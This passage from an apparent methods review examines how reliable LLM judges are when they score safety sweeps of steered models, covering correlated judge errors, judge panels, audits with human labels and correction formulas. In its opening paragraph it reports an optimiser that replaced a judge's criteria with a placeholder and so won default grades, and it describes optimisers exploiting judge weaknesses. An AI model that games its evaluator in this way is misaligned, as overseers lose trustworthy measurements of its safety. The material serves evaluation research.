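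In another of Wahi's incidents, the fault was in the program around the judge. An optimiser replaced the judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder, after which the program could not read the judge's answers and recorded a default grade of 3 out of 5 each time. The default happened to be closer to the reference grades than the judge's real grades had been, so the optimiser selected the broken version. A safety sweep has the same weakness if its program counts unreadable verdicts as harmless. Replacing the judge would not help if the new judge's verdicts passed through the same program.

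A search over free text can exploit a judge far more than a sweep over one number, partly because it tries more candidates. If the judge's errors vary independently between candidates, with a typical size of 1 point, the largest error in a candidate's favour will average about 1.2 points among five settings and about 2.4 among 80 rewrites. The larger difference is that free text can change responses in more ways. A steering coefficient can make responses blunter or more apologetic, but it cannot add keywords that raise the judge's score to every answer unless the steering vector already pushes that way. Neighbouring coefficients also tend to share the same errors, which leaves less to exploit. Finally, an optimiser that reads the judge's comments can target a weakness that a sweep could find only by chance.

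A LoRA correction trained on a judge's verdicts is closer to the free-text case, because training adjusts millions of parameters to suit the judge before any ranks are compared. A held-out judge could reveal this overfitting if the gap between the two judges' scores is larger for the trained models than for the original, even if both judges put the LoRA ranks in the same order.

### When two judges share a mistake

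A regret of zero under a held-out judge is reassuring only if the two judges would not make the same mistake. In the earlier example of settings A and B, a second judge with the same weakness as the first would also rank B, the more harmful setting, above A. The two rankings would match, so the measured regret would be zero even though B was truly worse by 1 point.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges from different companies fail together. Nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences, for instance by whether the first implies or contradicts the second. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth about

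k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. On the first dataset r was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 9.1 percent of those they were all wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Ambiguous items do not explain the result, since the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

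Picking judges from different companies helped only a little. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions for online shops. There the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Some of that difference may arise because two judges in the same family could be the same model with different prompts.

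Neither task involved harmfulness. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) includes a closer task, using 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. By the same formula, 32 judges were worth 1.7 independent ones on this task, compared with 2.0 to 2.2 on the study's three language tasks. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of comments from five levels of toxicity, so people disagreed about many of them. Judges should share fewer errors on plain refusals and plain compliance. But in the leave-one-out test described earlier, dedicated safety judges also tended to fail on the same difficult responses.

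A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the check. Suppose the selection judge and the held-out judge each pick the safer of two settings 80 percent of the time. When they agree, their choice is right 94 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 87 percent of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. The true figure for a sweep could be higher or lower, because these studies measured errors on single items. Shared errors are most harmful if they grow with the coefficient, because every judge may then prefer the same wrong setting.

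Disagreement between the judges is more informative than agreement, since it means that at least one judge has the order wrong, by whatever definition of harm the team uses. A held-out judge is therefore better for revealing a problem than for ruling one out. To make it more likely to reveal one, the second judge should differ from the first in more than who developed it. For example, a classifier trained on human labels might complement a prompted general model, provided that its training labels did not come from a similar model.

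### Panels of judges

A team can let several judges vote during selection instead of keeping a second judge in reserve. The usual argument for a panel is that the judges' individual quirks partly cancel out. In *SynthAVE*, the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. A panel also helps a team that has no human labels and so cannot tell which judge is best, because even a panel that is no better than its best member may well be better than a judge picked at random.

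Kohli's results are less favourable. On the first dataset, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. On the other two language datasets and a test of choosing the better of two responses, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Six of the nine judges each made the panel less accurate, presumably because their votes mostly repeated the errors of others. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or by a statistical estimate of each judge's error rates, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

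Choosing the panel's members more carefully may help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made its errors more varied. In these swaps, judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy replaced judges from the top six. A weaker judge with different errors can therefore add more than a strong one that makes the same errors as the others. The gains are probably somewhat exaggerated because the researchers measured them on the same items they used to choose the replacements.

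The voting rule also affects the measured rate of harmful responses. Suppose three judges each catch 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flag 3 percent of harmless ones, with independent errors. If one vote is enough to label a response harmful, the panel catches 99.9 percent of harmful responses but wrongly flags 8.7 percent of harmless ones. If 5 percent of responses are actually harmful, the panel would label about 13 percent harmful under this rule and 5.1 percent under a majority vote. With correlated errors, the two rules give more similar results, and the majority vote loses part of its advantage over a single judge.

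Using a panel's lowest score can also make it a poor guide for optimisation. Elganayni and colleagues tuned one model's instructions on the lowest score that any judge in an ensemble gave. This raised the lenient judge's score by 1.0 point and lowered the strict judge's by 0.8, compared with gains of 4.2 and 2.8 from tuning with each judge alone. They suspect that the judges' criticisms led to conflicting changes in the instructions. A numerical sweep doesn't use criticisms, so a panel might do better there, but this was a single run on one model and gives no reason to expect an improvement.

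Panels may be more useful for checking a choice than for making it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses one judge to guide training and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to rescore the results. A response meets a criterion only if all three agree. The researchers treat the panel as a stronger reference and not as the truth, which is prudent given how often Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong. For a safety sweep, a team with three judges could similarly select with the one it has validated best and keep the other two for the check, since no judge would be held out if all three voted during selection.

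## Testing the choice against human labels

Two judges that share a mistake can agree on the wrong setting. Human labelers can catch the mistake by applying the team's own definition of harm to the responses. Few teams can label a whole sweep by hand, but many could audit the two or three settings still in contention.

### Designing the audit

The audit uses responses to fresh test prompts that the judge has already labelled. For each shortlisted setting, the team then takes these steps:

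1. Write a rubric that defines harm and gives examples of difficult cases, such as partial instructions, full instructions with a disclaimer, dangerous advice that is wrong, and garbled text.
2. Draw one sample from the responses that the judge flagged as harmful and another from those that it passed as harmless.
3. Shuffle the samples from all settings together, and hide the setting and the judge's verdict.
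4. Have two people label every response independently, with "uncertain" as an option.
5. Have a third person, who also sees neither the setting nor the verdict, settle the disagreements and uncertain cases.

Annotators who know the judge's verdict may go along with it, and those who know that a response came from the strongest setting may expect it to be safe. Hiding the setting works less well if strong steering leaves recognisable traces, such as repetition. The second label helps researchers catch mistakes and measure how often annotators disagree.

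The separate samples are necessary because harmful responses that the judge misses are hard to find. In the earlier example, the judge catches 90 percent of harmful responses at setting A but only 50 percent at setting B, where cautious language surrounds the harmful answers. Of 1,000 responses per setting, it flags 82 at A and 63 at B. The team can label all the flagged responses, plus 300 of the passed responses at each setting. At two minutes per response, this takes each annotator about 25 hours.

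| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses, all labelled | 82 | 63 |
| Harmful among them | 54 | 35 |
| Passed responses | 918 | 937 |
| Passed responses labelled | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful among those labelled (expected) | 2 | 11 |
| Estimated harmful among all passed | 6 | 34 |
| Estimated true harmful-response rate | 6.0% | 6.9% |

The most informative numbers in the table are the missed harms, 2 in one setting and 11 in the other. If passed responses were equally likely to be misses in both settings, the 13 misses would split this unevenly only about 2 percent of the time.

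### Weighting the labels back to the full set

The team labelled every flagged response but only about a third of the passed ones, so each labelled passed response has to count about three times. The estimated true rate is

T = (h_F + N_P · h_P / n_P) / N

where h_F is the number of harmful responses among the flagged ones, N_P is the number of passed responses, n_P is how many of those people labelled, h_P is how many of the labelled ones were harmful, and N is the total.

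Without the weights, 56 of 382 labelled responses (15 percent) are harmful at A and 46 of 363 (13 percent) at B, so B would still look safer. The judge's sensitivity would look too high, at 96 percent for A and 76 percent for B. The weighted estimates are about 90 and 50 percent.

### Why one agreement figure is not enough

The judge ranks the two settings in the wrong order, even though it agrees with the true labels on 95 percent of the 2,000 responses, with a kappa of 0.62. Many researchers would accept a judge with those figures. Kappa is about 0.74 at A and 0.49 at B, but the overall figure averages the two and so doesn't show the difference.

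Reporting agreement for each setting is better but still doesn't show the direction of the errors. At setting A, the judge makes 34 mistakes in 1,000. The judged rate would be 3.4 percentage points too low if all 34 were missed harms, and 3.4 points too high if all were false alarms. The team needs the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate at each setting, along with the number of labels used to estimate them.

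*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people rate language models, compared a judge's scores with those of three people who saw neither the model's name nor the judge's score. The judge scored GPT outputs 0.33 points higher than the people did and Claude outputs 0.15 points higher. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but a single correlation over all outputs could not have revealed it.

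### Correcting the judged rate

If the team knows the judge's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f at a setting, it can work back from the judged rate P to the true rate T. Rearranging the formula from Lee and colleagues, P = f + (s − f)T, gives

T = (P − f) / (s − f)

or, in words, true rate = (judged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate). For settings A and B, with a false-positive rate of 3 percent at both, this gives

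- A: (8.2 − 3) / (90 − 3) = 6.0 percent
- B: (6.3 − 3) / (50 − 3) = 7.0 percent

and puts the settings in the right order. With the judge's average sensitivity over both settings, about 68 percent, the formula would give 8.0 percent for A and 5.0 percent for B. The false lead of B would grow from 1.9 points to 2.9. Fiedler's biology questions, where a correction with shared error rates confidently favoured the weaker model, are a real case of this.

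The correction also makes errors larger, because it divides by s − f. Its variance is approximately

Var(T) ≈ (Var(P) + (1 − T)² Var(f) + T² Var(s)) / (s − f)²

When harm is rare, T² is tiny, so uncertainty in the false-positive rate matters far more than uncertainty in the sensitivity. If the team had estimated setting B's error rates on a separate set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the corrected rate of 7.0 percent would have a standard error of 3.8 points, mostly because of uncertainty in the false-positive rate.

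Lee and colleagues argue that a corrected rate needs an interval that accounts for the limited numbers of both test prompts and human labels. They also propose a way to divide the labels between harmful and harmless responses. With the error rates of setting A, the formula above would assign about nine labels to harmless responses for every one assigned to a harmful response.

### How much uncertainty the audit adds

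Labelling flagged and passed responses from the test set is more precise than using a separate set, because people then count the false alarms directly. The remaining uncertainty comes from the passed responses that nobody read. It adds a standard error of 0.4 points to the rate at A, 0.8 to the rate at B, and 0.9 to the difference between them. Labelling the same number of randomly picked responses would instead add a standard error of 1.4 points to the difference.

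B led by 1.9 points on the judge's labels, but A leads by 0.9 in the audit. The 2.8-point discrepancy is three times the audit's standard error, so the team can be fairly sure that the judge's errors favoured B. The team still cannot be sure that A is safer, because the 1,000 prompts are only a sample. If the true labels for A and B differ on 6 percent of prompts, the total standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. Even if people labelled every response, the team would need about 2,400 prompts for a true difference of 1 point to be two standard errors from zero.

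An audit of this size is therefore better at detecting a large judge error than at ranking two nearly equal settings. It can also set an upper limit on missed harm. If people find no harmful responses among 300 that passed, the true share of harmful responses among all those that passed is probably below 1 percent.

### Combining many verdicts with few labels

A judge can label far more responses than people can read. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both sources. The judge labels N responses from a setting. People label n more, drawn at random from the same setting, and the judge labels those too. The estimate is

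T = judge's rate on N + (human rate on n − judge's rate on n)

The bracket measures the judge's bias at that setting and removes it. If the human labels are right, the estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, and a better judge only makes it more precise. A later version weights the judge's contribution by a factor λ, which the team estimates from the data:

T = human rate on n + λ(judge's rate on N − judge's rate on n)

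With λ = 1, this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. Suppose people label 500 responses per setting and the judge labels another 10,000. The human labels alone give a standard error of about 1.1 points at both settings. With the best λ, the standard error falls to 0.7 points at A and 1.0 at B. Combining the judge's verdicts with 500 human labels is as precise as using almost 1,100 human labels alone at A, but only about 650 at B, where the judge misses half of the harm.

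For yes-or-no verdicts, using the best λ is almost the same as reweighting flagged and passed responses to match their shares of the full set. The audit described above gets more from the same number of labels because the team decides how many flagged responses people read. Both methods need separate human labels for each setting, because subtracting the bias measured at A from the rate at B would leave in the error that depends on the setting.

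### What published audits have checked

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and measured how four models responded. They drew 185 of the 6,830 responses, five or six from each of 36 combinations of model and language pattern. Two people labelled them without seeing the model, the language pattern or the judges' verdicts. The two people's labels for whether a response was unsafe agreed with a kappa of 0.96. The two judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-flash, agreed with the final human labels on this question with kappas of 0.78 and 0.76. Both judges agreed more closely with the human labels on whether a response was a refusal, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.95.

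Of the 185 responses, 15 were unsafe. Each judge identified 14 of them, a sensitivity of 93 percent, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be as low as 68 percent. At least 21 of the 36 combinations contributed no unsafe responses, so the audit cannot be used to compare the judges' sensitivity across combinations.

The study's other figures show that the false-positive rate varies. In the audit, the Claude judge wrongly flagged 6 of 170 harmless responses, or 3.5 percent. At that rate it would have flagged about 60 of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,710 responses to the harmful requests, but it flagged 3. The correction formula would give GPT-5.4-mini an impossible true rate of −3.7 percent. The judge probably flagged so few because the model refused at least 97 percent of the requests, and judges seldom mistake a plain refusal for harm. A clearly negative corrected rate is a warning that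 the error rates were measured on the wrong kind of response.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared steering methods on several kinds of safety. For harmful requests, they checked Llama Guard 4 against human labels on 100 responses and found 96 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.92. The sample covered three main models, five methods and three ways of applying them, or about two responses per combination. The agreement and kappa together imply that about half of the responses were labeled harmful, far more than in a typical safety sweep, presumably because the researchers were steering models to stop refusing. If only 5 percent of responses were harmful, the same 96 percent agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.58. The models also wrote only 64 tokens per response, so neither the judge nor the human labelers could see harm that would have come later.

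The agreement rate in the audit by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, depends on the mix of responses sampled. Their judge labeled steered responses as normal, expressing the target concept, or corrupted. One person checked 102 of them, chosen partly by the judge's label, and agreed with the judge on 94 percent. The person disagreed on 4 of the 25 responses that the judge had called normal, but on only 2 of the other 77. If the judge labeled 80 percent of all responses normal, the same disagreement rates would give an overall agreement of about 87 percent.

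Three other studies compared people's average scores with the judge's for each method or setting, which is closer to what a sweep needs. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people rated 296 responses, and their average scores put five methods in the same order as the judge's, although the judge was stricter about fluency. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people used the judge's exact rubric, and their scores also put three conditions in the same order as the judge's.

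*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared human and judge scores across a sweep of steering coefficients (0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). Six people rated each of 200 messages on how closely it resembled a real user's short, informal style. The average human score rose from 2.23 to 3.77, and the judge's rose from 1.63 to 3.39. The judge's scores were lower at every coefficient, but the gap was smaller at the highest one, so the judge overstated the improvement by about 0.2 points. Both sets of scores ranked the coefficients in the same order.

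| Study | What the judge assessed | Responses people labelled | Result | Compared by method or setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Unsafe help | 185 | Kappa 0.78 and 0.76 | No |
| Siu and colleagues | Unsafe help | 100 | Kappa 0.92 | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Target concept, corruption | 102 | 94% agreement | No |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | Concept, relevance, fluency | 296 | Same order | Yes, five methods |
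| *From Geometry to Behavior* | Quality of analogies | 90 | Same order | Yes, three conditions |
| *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* | User-like style | 200 | Same trend | Yes, four coefficients |

The audits that concerned harm did not compare settings, and those that compared settings did not concern harm.

### Good agreement, poor choices

A judge can agree reasonably well with a reference and still be poor at choosing between similar candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and pick the best one for each prompt. The reference was a quality score stored with the dataset, not fresh human labels. Over all the responses, the judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47. To measure the quality of the choices, Landesberg used

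recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

where each term is an average reference score. Recovery was only 21 percent, and the judge picked the best response 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random pick.

The correlation was misleading because 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. For some prompts every candidate response was good, and for others every one was poor, and the judge's scores reflected this. The judge was much worse at telling apart responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. It also gave both responses the same score in two thirds of the pairs. In a small pilot with 24 prompts, where one model wrote all the candidate responses and another language model supplied the reference, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2 percent.

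A sweep is an easier task, because the average over hundreds of prompts can favour the better setting even if the judge is wrong about some of them. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be adequate for comparing whole systems. But neighbouring settings tend to produce similar responses, and a judge can reach high agreement on prompts that every setting refuses. A more relevant measure uses only the prompts on which people found one setting's response harmful and the other's harmless. The team can count how often the judge agreed with people about which response was harmful, how often it chose the other one, and how often it gave both the same verdict.

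The choice of audited settings matters for the same reason. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the similar responses. Including the model without steering in a safety audit could raise the correlation in the same way. *From Geometry to Behavior* found the reverse effect. Judge and human scores correlated at 0.81 for one model but at 0.50 for another, where steering had little effect and left less difference to detect.

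Asking the judge to compare two responses directly may help. On 7,000 pairs, this raised recovery from 21 to 61 percent, mainly by removing ties. But in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, full pairwise comparison did worse than separate scores. For safety, direct comparison would also expose the team's choice to the strong preference for apologies that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured.

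### Consensus among judges

When judges disagree, a team may conclude that its rubric is unclear and rewrite it until the judges agree. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether this makes the judges agree more with people. Five judges from three companies applied rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and general dialogue. The researchers split each rubric into clauses and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. A language model then rewrote those clauses without access to human labels.

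On the summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Their agreement with expert ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. As a control, they rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random. This barely affected agreement among the judges on the summaries. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the random rewriting than after the targeted rewriting, although chance could explain the difference.

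Han and Kim suggest that a rewrite can make every judge read an unclear clause the same way without matching what people meant by it. For example, a rewritten safety rubric might say that a disclaimer makes partial instructions safe. All the judges would then agree, and a held-out judge with the same rubric would confirm the choice of a setting that produces such responses. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original annotator instructions to decide what the clauses should mean.

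They also found an error that better agreement would have hidden. One medical criterion was met only if the response asked no follow-up questions. Given a response made up entirely of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, then marked it as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict. Safety rubrics with negative wording, such as "does not provide usable instructions", can lead to the same mistake.

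### The limits of human labels

Human annotators also make mistakes, and when harm is rare, a few false alarms can distort an audit. Suppose a single annotator wrongly labels 1 percent of harmless responses as harmful. Among 300 passed responses, that produces about three false alarms, which count as nine after weighting and add almost a percentage point to the estimated harm rate. At setting A, the annotator's false alarms would outnumber the real harms. Two independent annotators would rarely make the same mistake, so most of these errors would produce disagreements that a third person could resolve.

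Other disagreements are not careless mistakes. Siu and colleagues did not label their responses for traits such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking, because they lacked the context to label them consistently. They relied on an earlier study's labels and treated the results as trends, not precise measurements. Agreement also depends partly on how clearly the rubric defines its subject. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) checked a judge on 432 steered responses and found that the judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.96 for the most specific concepts and at 0.81 for the broadest.

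If annotators keep disagreeing about borderline responses after discussing the rubric, a majority vote hides a real difference of opinion. The team can instead calculate each setting's rate twice, once with the borderline responses counted as harmful and once without them. If the same setting is best both times, the disagreement does not affect the choice.

Most annotators, like the raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judge whether a response complies with a harmful request, and few have the expertise to tell whether its instructions would work. Zhou and colleagues asked whether a response contained operationally useful content, but even they warn against treating judged rates as comparable measures of actual harm. The danger of a compliant response can also vary with the setting. Strong steering can damage a model's knowledge, so a strongly steered model may comply as often as a mildly steered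 one but give instructions that are less likely to work. Compliance labels would make the two settings look equally harmful, and only a specialist who checked the content could tell them apart.
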